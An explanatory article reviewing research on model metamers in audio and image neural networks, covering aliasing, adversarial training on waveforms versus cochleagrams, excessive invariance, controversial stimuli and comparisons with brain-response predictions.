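A recording enters the network as a waveform, a list of numbers that traces the changing air pressure. The clips last two seconds and have 20,000 values per second, so each is a list of 40,000 numbers. A fixed stage then turns the waveform into a cochleagram, a picture of sound energy over time and frequency. The name comes from the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound by frequency. Feather and colleagues compute it in four steps:

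1. A bank of 211 filters splits the waveform into frequency bands between 50 and 10,000 hertz. The filters follow measurements of human hearing, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones.
2. The program extracts the envelope of each band, the outline of how its strength changes over time. A steady 1,000-hertz tone swings up and down 1,000 times a second, but its envelope is a flat line.
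3. It raises each envelope value to the power of 0.3, which imitates compression in the ear. A tenfold increase in amplitude then only doubles the value, since 10^0.3 is about 2.
4. It smooths the result and keeps 200 values per second.

This produces a grid of 211 frequency bands by 390 time points (a few are lost at the edges of the clip). A convolutional network can process the grid much like a picture. CochResNet50 passes it to a ResNet50, and CochCNN9 passes it to a smaller network with nine stages.

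Both networks learned to name the word in the middle of a clip. The training set contained 230,356 clips of 793 different words, spoken by 432 people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* or Wikipedia articles. During training, most clips had other sounds mixed in, such as animals or machines, at levels from 10 dB below the speech to 10 dB above it. On new clips mixed in the same way, CochResNet50 named 86.8 percent of the words correctly and CochCNN9 named 66.7 percent.

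The metamer search can compute gradients back through all four steps of the cochleagram, so it adjusts the waveform itself and produces a sound that people can listen to.

### The listening task

In the 2023 experiments, each listener heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle. As they typed, matching words from a list of 793 appeared, and they could submit only a word on the list. The 400 reference clips had no background noise, and each had a different word in the middle. As in the image experiments, nobody heard two versions of the same clip.

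Random guessing would be right once in 793 trials, or 0.13 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent in the image task, which makes the scores much easier to interpret. In the first experiment, 20 listeners gave about 440 answers for each stage, and random guessing would get fewer than one of these right on average. Even a score of 5 percent would therefore mean that listeners had heard something of the word. Narrowing down the options also helps much less than it does with 16 pictures. A listener who ruled out nine-tenths of the list would still be right only about once in 80 guesses.

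Sound quality matters more than picture quality in online experiments, so the researchers first tested whether people were wearing headphones. Only 224 of 377 passed. After a demonstration, catch trials and other exclusions, 120 people remained, 20 in each of six experiments.

In the 2019 study, 16 listeners did the listening task in the laboratory and correctly identified 86.3 percent of words in natural recordings. Online listeners later did about as well with different clips, so people have little trouble with the task when the speech is intact.

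### Aliasing

In a 2019 study, listeners could recognize speech metamers from the networks' early layers but not from the deepest ones. The researchers suspected that this was partly because of how the networks shrink their activations between layers.

Convolutional networks regularly downsample, which means that they pass on fewer values than they received. A list of values can represent only fluctuations slow enough for its spacing. If a signal contains faster ones, downsampling turns them into slower patterns that were never there, an error called aliasing. For example, suppose the activations along the time axis are

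1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

and the next layer keeps every second value, starting with the first. It receives 1, 1, 1, 1, just as it would if the activations had been a constant 1. The fast alternation and the constant signal have become metamers, even though the average of the first is only half that of the second.

The standard remedy is to smooth the signal before downsampling. If each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbor, the alternating signal becomes 0.5 everywhere and the constant signal stays at 1, so the next layer receives different inputs. The alternating signal and a constant 0.5 still produce the same input, but they have the same average, so the network loses only fine detail.

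Many networks leave out the smoothing. A common method, max pooling, passes on the largest value in each small group, which also gives 1, 1, 1, 1 for the alternating signal. The search for a metamer can therefore add fast fluctuations that produce the same responses in later layers as the slower patterns of speech, although a listener can hear the difference.

The group therefore changed the pooling in its sound networks to smooth the activations before downsampling them. This made the networks' metamers more recognizable, but those from the deepest layers remained unrecognizable. Aliasing evidently caused some of the mismatch, and a similar change later improved recognizability for an image network, LowpassAlexNet, mainly at intermediate stages. Feather and colleagues consider these improvements consistent with the idea that biological sensory systems also avoid aliasing.

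### Untrained networks and other tasks

Training changes a network's filters but not its architecture, which includes pooling. To separate the effects of architecture and training, the 2019 study compared an untrained network, which had random weights, with networks trained on words, environmental sounds or both. The comparison suggested that training is one source of invariances that people lack.

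Training teaches a network to recognize words, which requires discarding information. The random weights of an untrained network don't favor discarding one feature of speech over another, so much of what a listener needs can survive by chance. Training rewards a network for giving the same answer to different recordings of a word, but it doesn't penalize the network for giving that answer to sounds that never occur in the recordings, including sounds that nobody would hear as the word.

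A network trained only to distinguish environmental sounds, such as rain and barking, could reasonably treat two spoken words as the same sound. If people could not recognize its speech metamers, that would not make it a bad model of how they hear rain. A network trained to recognize both speech and environmental sounds has to keep more information, which might bring it closer to human hearing.

### CochCNN9 and CochResNet50

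In the first sound experiment in the 2023 paper, 20 listeners heard metamers from 17 stages of the two networks. Human recognition fell markedly for metamers from the late stages of both networks, while each network continued to recognize its own metamers. For both networks, the difference between human and network recognition was significant and depended significantly on the stage (P < 0.0001). Late-stage metamers sounded like noise, and their cochleagrams looked like noise.

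The networks must ignore more than background noise, because listeners usually could not type the words in these metamers. Some noise in the metamers would be expected, since the networks had learned to recognize words against a background of other sounds. But people can do this too, so they should have been able to type the word if a metamer were just the original word with moderate noise added.

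The two networks differ considerably in depth and accuracy. CochResNet50 made well under half as many errors as CochCNN9, but its late-stage metamers were still not recognizable. Yet both networks are among the best available predictors of responses in the human auditory cortex.

### An older model of auditory cortex

The group also tested Spectemp, a hand-designed model that plays much the same role for hearing as HMAX does for vision. It starts with the same kind of cochleagram and applies 110 filters, each tuned to a particular pattern of change. Some respond to energy that rises and falls over time, at rates from 0.5 to 64 times a second. Others respond to ripples across frequency, and most respond to a combination of the two, such as energy sweeping upward in pitch. The model then squares each filter's output to get its power and averages that power over the whole clip within each frequency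 band.

The higher-rate filters were hard to match, so the search began with the slowest and broadest patterns and gradually added the rest. Twenty people listened to the metamers. Those from the first two stages were fully recognizable and sounded very similar to the original recordings, but nobody could make out the words in metamers that matched only the averages.

The averaging step removes the order of events. Swapping two words in a clip would barely change the average power in each filter, but it could change which word is in the middle. A single pooling operation is enough to make the metamers unrecognizable, as with HMAX, whose last step discards the location of each pattern.

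Spectemp's early stages also help rule out the cochleagram as the cause. The cochleagram discards the rapid oscillations within each band and keeps only their envelope. Metamers from Spectemp's first two stages match the original only in what the cochleagram keeps, yet listeners recognized them easily, so identifying the words did not require the discarded information. CochCNN9 and CochResNet50 begin with the same cochleagram, so whatever makes their metamers hard to recognize must arise in the layers that follow it.

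### Adversarial training in two places

An image network receives pixels directly, so the pixels are the obvious place to add an adversarial perturbation. In a sound network, the perturbation can be added to either the waveform or the cochleagram, and Feather and colleagues tried both. The table shows each kind of training, the maximum perturbation size as a share of the signal's L2 norm, and each network's accuracy at naming words in noise.

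| Perturbation during training | Relative size | CochCNN9 | CochResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 86.8% |
| Waveform, L2, ε = 0.5 | 2.5% | not tested | 78.1% |
| Waveform, L2, ε = 1 | 5% | 48.1% | 70.5% |
| Waveform, L∞, ε = 0.002 | 2% | 60.4% | 83.5% |
| Cochleagram, L2, ε = 0.5 | 1.2% | 57.2% | 80.4% |
| Cochleagram, L2, ε = 1 | 2.5% | 48.0% | 71.4% |

Each relative size is the norm of the perturbation divided by the norm of the signal. The program scales every waveform to a root-mean-square value of 0.1, so a waveform of 40,000 numbers has a norm of 0.1 × √40,000 = 20. A perturbation with a norm of 1 is 5 percent of that, or 26 dB weaker than the sound. The average cochleagram has a norm of about 41. Percentages for the waveform and the cochleagram cannot be compared, because a 1 percent change in the waveform can change the cochleagram by much more or much less than 1 percent.

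The perturbations may also be audible. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* that people can often hear perturbations of this sort when they change a sound network's answer. Feather and colleagues describe theirs only as faint and unlikely to stand out.

Training on waveform perturbations made metamers more recognizable in four of the five cases. The exception was CochResNet50 trained with the L2 limit of 1, whose metamers were no more recognizable than those of the standard network (P = 0.59). The estimated effect was tiny, at 1.5 percent of the relevant variance. Surprisingly, the same network did benefit from the smaller limit of 0.5, so a stronger attack during training evidently does not guarantee more recognizable metamers.

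Training on cochleagram perturbations helped both networks at both limits, and its effects were much larger than those of training on waveform perturbations. The type of training accounted for more than 84 percent of the relevant variance in every comparison with a standard network. For the four cases where waveform training helped, Feather and colleagues report only that the figure was more than 33 percent. Many late-stage metamers were still unrecognizable after either kind of training.

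Cochleagram training also did better in direct comparisons, where the same people listened to metamers from both kinds of network (P < 0.04 in each case). The only waveform training in these experiments used the L2 limit of 1. For CochResNet50, this was the one condition that had shown no benefit, so the comparison is weaker evidence. The result for CochCNN9 is more convincing because its waveform training had worked. In both architectures, the two networks trained with a limit of 1 were almost equally accurate at naming words, so accuracy does not explain the difference.

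### Random perturbations

The group again trained control networks on random perturbations of the same kind and size. These controls were nearly as accurate as the standard networks, but their metamers were significantly less recognizable than those of the matching adversarially trained networks, whether the perturbations applied to the waveform or to the cochleagram. This was true even for CochResNet50 with waveform perturbations, where adversarial training had not made metamers more recognizable than the standard network's. That result suggests that the control's metamers were slightly less recognizable than the standard network's.

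These controls rule out random changes of the same size as an explanation, but they provide little evidence about larger ones. A random perturbation with a norm of 1, spread over the 82,290 values of a cochleagram, changes each value by about 0.0035. Dapello and colleagues added noise to the cochleagram of a CochResNet50, and in their best version the noise had a standard deviation of 0.125. That is about 36 times the change from the random perturbation and nearly equal to the average value in a cochleagram. The noise made the network more resistant to adversarial perturbations of the waveform, even when they switched it off after training. They did not test whether people could recognize the network's metamers, so strong random noise might still help, even though weak noise did not.

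### Why the place might matter

Feather and colleagues conclude that perturbing an intermediate stage may sometimes help more than perturbing the input, but they do not establish why. One possible reason is the compression in the cochleagram. If the envelope of a quiet band rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its compressed value rises from 0.063 to 0.126. If the envelope of a loud band rises by the same amount, from 0.1 to 0.1009, its compressed value rises by only about 0.001, so the change has nearly 50 times as much effect in the quiet band.

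An attack on the waveform can therefore be most effective when it adds faint sound where the recording is almost silent. A network trained against such attacks may learn mainly to ignore that faint sound, which would do little to remove its other invariances. If the limit is set on the cochleagram instead, a given change counts the same wherever it occurs, so the attack can concentrate on the frequencies and moments that most affect the network's answer, including the loud parts that carry much of the speech.

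A second possibility is that cochleagram attacks cover more kinds of change. Neighboring filters overlap, so a change to the waveform that affects one band usually affects the next. An attack on the cochleagram can change a single value without changing its neighbors, even if no real sound could produce the result. Like an attack on the pixels of an image, it acts directly on the input to the trained layers. Training against cochleagram attacks also made the networks substantially more resistant to waveform attacks.

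It is less clear why training on cochleagrams that no sound could produce should make metamers more recognizable, since metamers are always real sounds. Such training might make the network less sensitive in general, including to changes that real sounds can produce. To test whether the impossible changes matter, one could train a network against cochleagram attacks limited to changes that some waveform could produce. If its metamers were just as recognizable, the impossible changes would not be the reason for the benefit.

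## Why robustness scores do not predict recognizability

Adversarial training usually makes a network's metamers more recognizable, but one version of CochResNet50 became more resistant to perturbations without any such benefit. A network can improve in one respect without improving in the other because resistance and recognizability concern opposite errors. If a network is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, changes that people ignore can alter its responses. Unrecognizable metamers show what researchers call excessive invariance, meaning that the network's responses stay the same despite changes that people notice.

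### Two separate conditions

In terms of the four sets that belong to each reference, and writing ⊆ for "lies entirely inside", a network fully resists adversarial perturbations if

human metamers ⊆ model class

and it passes the metamer test if

model metamers ⊆ human class

Adversarial training is designed to meet the first condition, which does not involve model metamers, so a network can meet that condition and still fail the metamer test.

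A small example shows all four combinations. Suppose two numbers describe every image. The first, a, is how bear-like its shape is, and the second, b, is the strength of a pattern unrelated to bears. People call an image a bear if a is above 0, and they cannot tell two images apart if neither number differs by more than 0.2. The reference image has a = 1 and b = 0. The first three networks in the table compute one score and answer "bear" if it is above 0. The last network computes one score for "bear" and another for "not a bear", and gives the answer with the higher score.

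| Scores | Looks like the reference, but the network answers "not a bear" | Metamer that people don't call a bear |
|---|---|---|
| a + 10b | (1, −0.2) | (−1, 0.2) |
| a + b | none | (−1, 2) |
| a | none | none |
| a + 5b and −5b | (1, −0.2) | none |

Cutting the weight on b from 10 to 1 removes the first network's vulnerability, but the network still has metamers that people would not call bears. These metamers are farther from the reference, because b now has to rise by 2 instead of 0.2 to offset the same loss of shape. The last network has no metamers except the reference itself, since its two scores together determine both a and b, but a faint pattern still changes its answer.

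*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) points out that the same image can show a network to be too sensitive or too invariant, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose people call an image a dog and a network calls it a goose. If the comparison is a photograph of a dog, the network is too sensitive, because its answer has changed while people's has not. If the comparison is a photograph of a goose, the network is too invariant, because its answer has stayed the same while people's has changed.

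Robustness scores count only mistakes on images within a small distance of a photograph. A metamer that began as noise is usually much farther from any photograph than that, so even a perfect robustness score would be little help in predicting whether people would recognize it.

### Exact metamers from an invertible network

Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet network that discards no information until its last step. Its output contains as many numbers as the image does, but the classifier uses only the first 1,000, which are the class scores. The network misclassified 29.5 percent of ImageNet photographs, about the same as VGG-19 (28.7 percent).

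Every operation in this network can be reversed, so the researchers could make metamers without a search. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backward to get the image that produces both. The images looked like the second photograph, although all 1,000 scores were exactly those of the first. An ordinary ResNet152 cannot be run backward, but a gradient search on it gave similar results, with scores that matched approximately.

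The network's complete output would pass the metamer test perfectly, as would any transformation that loses no information. All the excessive invariance comes from the last step, where the classifier uses only 1,000 of the output's numbers. The output still contains the information that people would use, but that information doesn't affect the decision.

These images are not directly comparable with the metamers in the recognition experiments. Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately gave them the content of another photograph, whereas the standard search optimizes only for a match to the reference. They also judged the images by eye instead of testing participants. Their results show that a network can have metamers that look like a different object, but not how often a search from noise would find one.

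A simpler task shows how a network can be accurate while ignoring most of what matters. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the network has to classify which sphere the point is on. Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network that was right every time, yet they could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output.

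They cite earlier work in which networks ignored up to 60 percent of the dimensions in this task with almost no loss of accuracy. The squares of a point's 100 coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 100 on the outer one. The squares of just 40 coordinates typically add up to about 0.4 or about 40, so a network that uses only those 40 can still easily tell the spheres apart. But anyone who knows which coordinates the network ignores can enlarge them until a point on the inner sphere reaches the outer one, and the network's output will not change.

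### Why training leaves the invariance in place

Jacobsen and colleagues trace part of the problem to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. Let y be the label, x the image, s the class scores and n the numbers the classifier ignores. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Since an invertible network loses nothing,

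I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The last term is the information n adds about the label once s is known. Training with cross-entropy increases I(y; s). Suppose every bear in the training photographs has both brown fur and round ears, and no other animal has either. If a network's scores depend only on fur, they already contain all the information about the label, so the last term is zero and training does not push the network to use the ears. The network will then classify an image with a bear's fur and a dog's head as a bear.

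To test this, they added an extra clue to the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8 percent of images without the pixel, even though the digits were intact. In another version, each digit had its own type of background texture, and the error rate was 87.8 percent when the textures were shuffled.

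Their remedy adds a second classifier, trained to predict the label from n. The main network is trained to make that classifier fail, so it has to move everything that reveals the label into the scores. This cut the invertible network's errors from 57.1 to 34.7 percent when the pixel was absent, and from 73.7 to 60.0 percent when the textures were shuffled. On ordinary digits, the new network's metamers changed only the style of the handwriting.

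Jacobsen and colleagues tested the remedy only on digits. Cross-entropy on labels cannot be the whole cause of unrecognizable metamers, because self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, produce them too.

### When robustness training adds invariance

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows that training against perturbations can even make excessive invariance worse. For an image x, let ε*(x) be the norm of the smallest change that makes people give it a different label. If the training limit ε is larger than ε*(x), the network learns to keep the same label for some changed images that people would label differently. If ε is smaller, the training gives no protection against changes larger than ε that still leave people's label the same.

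No choice of ε avoids both problems, because the norm of a change is a poor guide to what the change means to people. In one ImageNet photograph, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. They also prove that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as solving the recognition task, because such a measure would let one classify any image perfectly by finding the nearest labeled example.

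They ran their experiments on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. The L∞ limits went up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 25 times the limit of 4/255 that is common for ImageNet. For each of 100 digits, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original toward it within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the altered images.

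At a perturbation limit of 0.4, at least 70 percent of people agreed on a new label for 37 percent of the program's images and 88 percent of the handmade ones. When people agreed on a new label for one of the program's images, an ordinary network gave that label 51 percent of the time, while a network trained against perturbations of up to 0.3 gave it 16 percent of the time. Networks trained against larger perturbations matched people's labels less often on these images.

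One of the networks came with a mathematical proof that it would classify at least 87 percent of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label for 96 percent of the program's images, but people's labels matched its answers for only 63 percent of those images and 12 percent of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the right answer stays the same within that limit.

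Networks can learn this excessive robustness because the training data contain clues that remain useful after large changes. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST even after a change of 0.4, though it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried to train one small MNIST network against both errors. They used 500 altered digits made with the same program and labeled by ten people. The table shows how often the network answered correctly, which for altered digits means giving the new label people chose.

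| Training | Ordinary digits | Perturbed digits | Altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against perturbations | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against perturbations, then on altered digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| On both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gave the best compromise, but no method did better than standard training on altered digits. The last two columns are based on only 100 test images each, so differences of a few points mean little.

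These results seem to conflict with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a similar conflict between their results and those of Engstrom and colleagues, who found that robust networks rarely produce similar activations for images that people classify differently. They argue that the trade-off applies to a network's final answers to images within a limited distance, not to the activations in its feature layers. The size of the perturbations probably matters too. The ImageNet experiments limited perturbations to an L2 distance of 3, far below the 19 needed to turn the goldfinch into a pineapple, so adversarial training would seldom have taught those networks to ignore a change of object.

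Robust ImageNet networks still have large blind spots. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually changed a photograph of one class toward a photograph of another. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would affect the network's confidence, then added a tiny correction to keep the confidence high. A standard ResNet50 still classified a photograph of a goose as "goose" with high confidence after it had plainly turned into a Scottish terrier.

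The method also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet50, although traces of the first photograph were sometimes visible. It preserves only the model's confidence in one class, so the images belong to that class for the model but are not metamers. Evidently, a robust model can still assign a class to images that people would clearly call something else.

### Graph neural networks

Excessive invariance also occurs in networks that don't process images or sounds. A graph neural network processes items and the links between them, such as scientific papers and their citations. It predicts a paper's subject by combining the paper's features, such as which words it contains, with those of the papers linked to it.

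*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* covers six network designs and five datasets. To make the metamers, the search kept the graph's links fixed, started from random features and adjusted them to match the first layer's activations. On the three citation datasets, the metamers' features had a cosine similarity of 8 to 43 percent with the originals (100 percent means the same proportions). The networks still gave 93 to nearly 100 percent of the papers the same label as they did with the original features.

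Part of the reason is the same as for image networks. When a layer has far fewer activations than there are input values, the input can change slightly in many directions without affecting the activations. Of the three modifications tested, adversarial training reduced the excess invariance most consistently. Wider layers also reduced it, but none of the three modifications removed it entirely.

A search over the links instead of the features failed. The graphs it found had almost the same structure as the originals, yet only about 80 percent of the labels matched. The paper concludes that structural metamers do not exist for these networks, but a failed search cannot establish that.

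No people took part, and they probably couldn't have, since nobody recognizes a paper from a long list of ones and zeros. Cosine similarity is a weak substitute for recognition because two papers on the same subject may share few words, and a network should still give them the same label. The result therefore shows that these networks are highly invariant, but not how much of the invariance is a mistake.

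### Robustness and recognizability across networks

Feather and colleagues compared each network's robustness score with how often people recognized its metamers. The metamers came from the network's final stage, or from the last convolutional stage for sound networks. The robustness score was the network's average accuracy under two kinds of perturbation, relative to its accuracy on natural images or sounds. For images, the perturbations were L2 with ε = 3 and L∞ with ε = 4/255.

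| Networks | Compared with recognizability | Spearman's ρ | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 image networks | Adversarial robustness | 0.73 | < 0.001 |
| 17 sound networks | Adversarial robustness | 0.63 | 0.004 |
| 25 adversarially trained image networks | Adversarial robustness | 0.31 | 0.099 |
| 26 image networks | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | −0.16 | 0.227 |
| 26 image networks | Accuracy on other unusual images | −0.17 | 0.215 |

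The first two correlations look strong mostly because of the gap between adversarially trained networks and all the others. Only five of the 26 image networks had adversarial training. If those five ranked highest on both measures, the other 21 had no robustness, and the measures were otherwise unrelated, the correlation would still be about 0.68. Among the sound networks with adversarial training, Feather and colleagues saw no obvious relationship between the measures.

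The 25 adversarially trained networks from a public robustness benchmark are a better test. They varied considerably in robustness and in how recognizable their metamers were, but the correlation between the two was weak and not significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could be from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship remains possible. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognizable.

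Networks that were more accurate on unusual images, such as line drawings or photographs with added noise, did not tend to have more recognizable metamers either, even though the 26 networks included several trained on very large datasets.

Robust networks can also have metamers that look natural but are hard to recognize. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* reports this for images that match several robust transformers at once.

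### Two equally robust networks

Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet whose robustness came from their design rather than from adversarial training. LowpassAlexNet reduces aliasing much as the group's sound networks do. VOneAlexNet begins with a block of fixed filters modeled on the visual area V1, and its designers added noise to the block's output during training.

The two networks were about equally resistant to every kind of adversarial perturbation tested, and both were more resistant than the standard AlexNet. Both were also more resistant to "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but get a confident answer from a network. If robustness determined recognizability, the two networks' metamers should have been about equally recognizable.

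Twenty people recognized LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's (P < 0.0001). The choice of network accounted for 79 percent of the relevant variance. The advantage was large for metamers from intermediate stages but small for those from the final stages.

One pair of networks cannot show how often robustness fails to predict recognizability, but it does show that networks with equal robustness scores can have very different invariances. The correlations used only one late stage per network, so they would have missed most of LowpassAlexNet's improvement.

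### Controversial images

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust networks with controversial stimuli, inputs optimized to make two models disagree. They used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers available, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four had adversarial training with an L∞ limit of 4/255. Under a strong attack of that size, they still classified 42 to 62 percent of photographs correctly.

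To make an image, the researchers chose two of the classifiers and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, produced candidate images from a list of 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two classes. In each round, an evolutionary search tried 22 candidates and moved toward those that minimized

−log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car)

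where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their targets. The sum is near zero only if the first classifier is almost certain of a lion and the second is almost certain of a race car. The search used no gradients.

The researchers kept the three most controversial images for each combination of classifier pair and ordered class pair. Four classifiers give six pairs and eight classes give 56 ordered pairs, so there were 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, giving ten judgments per image. Participants chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

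Each classifier agreed with people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on images made to target it (guessing would give 50 percent). People were not simply guessing, because the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. The classifiers' agreement with people stayed near 50 percent even when all ten people made the same choice (45.3 to 54.5 percent) and when people said they were certain (48.0 to 52.6 percent).

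The four results had to average near 50 percent because the two classifiers always give opposite answers to an image made for them, so exactly one is right whichever class a person chooses. But a single classifier could have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where people's choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent on its own images. None of the four stood out in the actual results, which is more informative than their average.

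A measure that also accounted for confidence was weakly related to people's judgments for the two convolutional networks, at 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The relationship was not significant for the two transformers.

Classifiers the search did not target are a fairer test of general agreement, because nothing forces their average agreement with people to be 50 percent. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 percent of the time on images made for the other three. Reznik and colleagues then tested another 17 robust classifiers on all 1,008 images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2 percent. Participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

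Among these 17 classifiers, agreement with people was not significantly related to robustness, accuracy on ordinary photographs or model size. The study used only classifiers with the same type and size of limit, so other kinds of robustness might give a different result.

Unlike a metamer, a controversial image does not have to match a reference and only has to make a model classify it confidently. The test checks whether people would put every image in the model's class into the same class. This is stricter than requiring it only of metamers, which are a subset of those images. The search also favors images on which models disagree, and BigGAN acts as a strong prior that keeps the images object-like. Participants had only two options, so a correct answer does not mean they would have named the object unprompted.

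Reznik and colleagues tested only robust networks, so their results do not show whether adversarial training makes networks agree with people more than standard training does. They cite earlier work by Golan and colleagues, who used digits and small photographs and found that people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with a standard one. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognizable, so the new study used BigGAN.

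Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the fact that adversarial training does not directly determine where class boundaries should be for images far from the training photographs, such as the controversial images.

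## Comparison with predictions of brain responses

Neuroscientists most often judge these networks by how well they predict recorded brain responses. Standard and robust networks score similarly, even though people recognize metamers from robust networks far more often. Either the brain scores leave out something important, or a model of the brain does not need the property that recognizability measures.

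### Fitting a network to brain recordings

No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers connect the two with a linear map. It predicts a brain response as a weighted sum of the activations at one stage:

predicted response = c + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The activations a₁, a₂ and so on change with the stimulus, while the constant c and the weights stay the same. The response can be the firing rate of a neuron or the signal from a voxel, a small block of tissue in a functional MRI (fMRI) scan. These scans track changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Researchers choose the weights that best fit the responses to some of the stimuli, then use them to predict the responses to the rest. The score is usually the share of the variation in the remaining responses that the predictions explain.

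For hearing, Feather and colleagues used fMRI recordings from an earlier study, in which eight people listened to 165 natural sounds, including speech, music, animals and machines. For each voxel, they fitted the weights using 83 sounds and predicted the responses to the other 82, then repeated this with nine other random splits. A stage usually has more activations than there are training sounds, so some set of weights would fit all 83 responses perfectly, including their noise. To prevent this, they used ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, λ(w₁² + w₂² + …), that keeps the weights small. They also adjusted the scores for measurement noise, since even a perfect model cannot predict random variation between scans.

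### Recognizability and brain scores

For 26 image networks, the group took scores from Brain-Score, a public platform that compares networks with recordings from macaque monkeys. The recordings come from the visual areas V1, V2 and V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area important for recognizing objects. For each area, the group found the stage of each network that best predicted one set of recordings, then took that stage's score on a separate set. They compared this score with how often people recognized metamers from the same stage.

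The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none of the four correlations was significant after Bonferroni correction. This correction multiplies each P value by the number of tests, because running more tests makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. With 26 networks and four areas, only a correlation of roughly 0.45 or more would have been significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

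Measurement noise does not explain the weak correlations. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation one could expect, given measurement error, if two quantities were perfectly related. For IT, the group estimated reliabilities of 0.97 for the recognition scores and 0.87 for the brain scores, which gives a ceiling of √(0.97 × 0.87), or 0.92. The actual correlation was far lower. The networks' brain scores were also fairly similar, while the recognizability of their metamers varied widely.

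The comparison combines monkey recordings with human recognition. It includes only the network stages used in the metamer experiments, and some networks might have scored higher at other stages.

For 17 sound networks, the correlation over all auditory voxels was −0.06. With so few networks, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. In voxels selective for speech, the correlation was 0.58, against a noise ceiling of 0.78. It was significant before correction but not after (P = 0.08). A relationship is most plausible in these voxels because the listeners' task was to recognize words. Testing more networks would therefore be worthwhile, since this result does not show that the two measures are unrelated.

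The group also compared the sound networks with the brain using representational similarity analysis, which needs no fitted weights. It measures how much the network activations differ for each pair of sounds and how much the voxel responses differ, then correlates the two sets of differences. The conclusions were similar, so the flexibility of the linear map cannot be the only reason why brain scores predict recognizability so poorly.

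### Why natural stimuli can hide differences

Many different networks predict brain responses about equally well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues) compared nine architectures with human fMRI responses to 62 images of objects, and all nine predicted them well after training and fitting. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which hundreds of models had correlations with responses in high-level visual cortex that were within 0.1 of one another.

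One reason is that features occur together in nature. Suppose a brain region responds only to an animal's shape and a model detects only fur. If shape and fur have a correlation of 0.9 across a set of photographs, the model's predictions will also have a correlation of 0.9 with the region's responses. Testing the model on held-out photographs will not reveal that it detects the wrong feature, because shape and fur are correlated in those too. But if researchers synthesize images that combine shapes and textures at random, the correlation will fall to zero.

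*Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli* (Norman-Haignere and McDermott, 2018) found this problem in hearing by comparing fMRI responses to natural sounds with responses to synthetic sounds that matched them according to a traditional model of hearing. The responses were equivalent in primary auditory cortex but very different in other auditory regions, including those selective for music or speech. The model was evidently missing something that matters in those regions. Its predictions showed this less clearly because features were correlated across the natural sounds.

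The linear map could in principle remove some of the differences between networks by giving little weight to features irrelevant to the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested this in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*. They fitted 14 networks to human fMRI responses from visual areas selective for faces, bodies and scenes, then searched for small perturbations that would change the predicted responses. The networks had nearly equal prediction scores but differed much more in how sensitive their predictions were to these perturbations. In one example, a barely visible perturbation to a photograph of a face moved the predicted response of the face area far outside its expected range. The same perturbation with its values shuffled had almost no effect. Predictions based on adversarially trained networks were much more stable.

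The linear map therefore did not remove the networks' vulnerability. But McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan people looking at the perturbed images. They assumed that a change people cannot see would hardly affect these areas, which is plausible but not certain.

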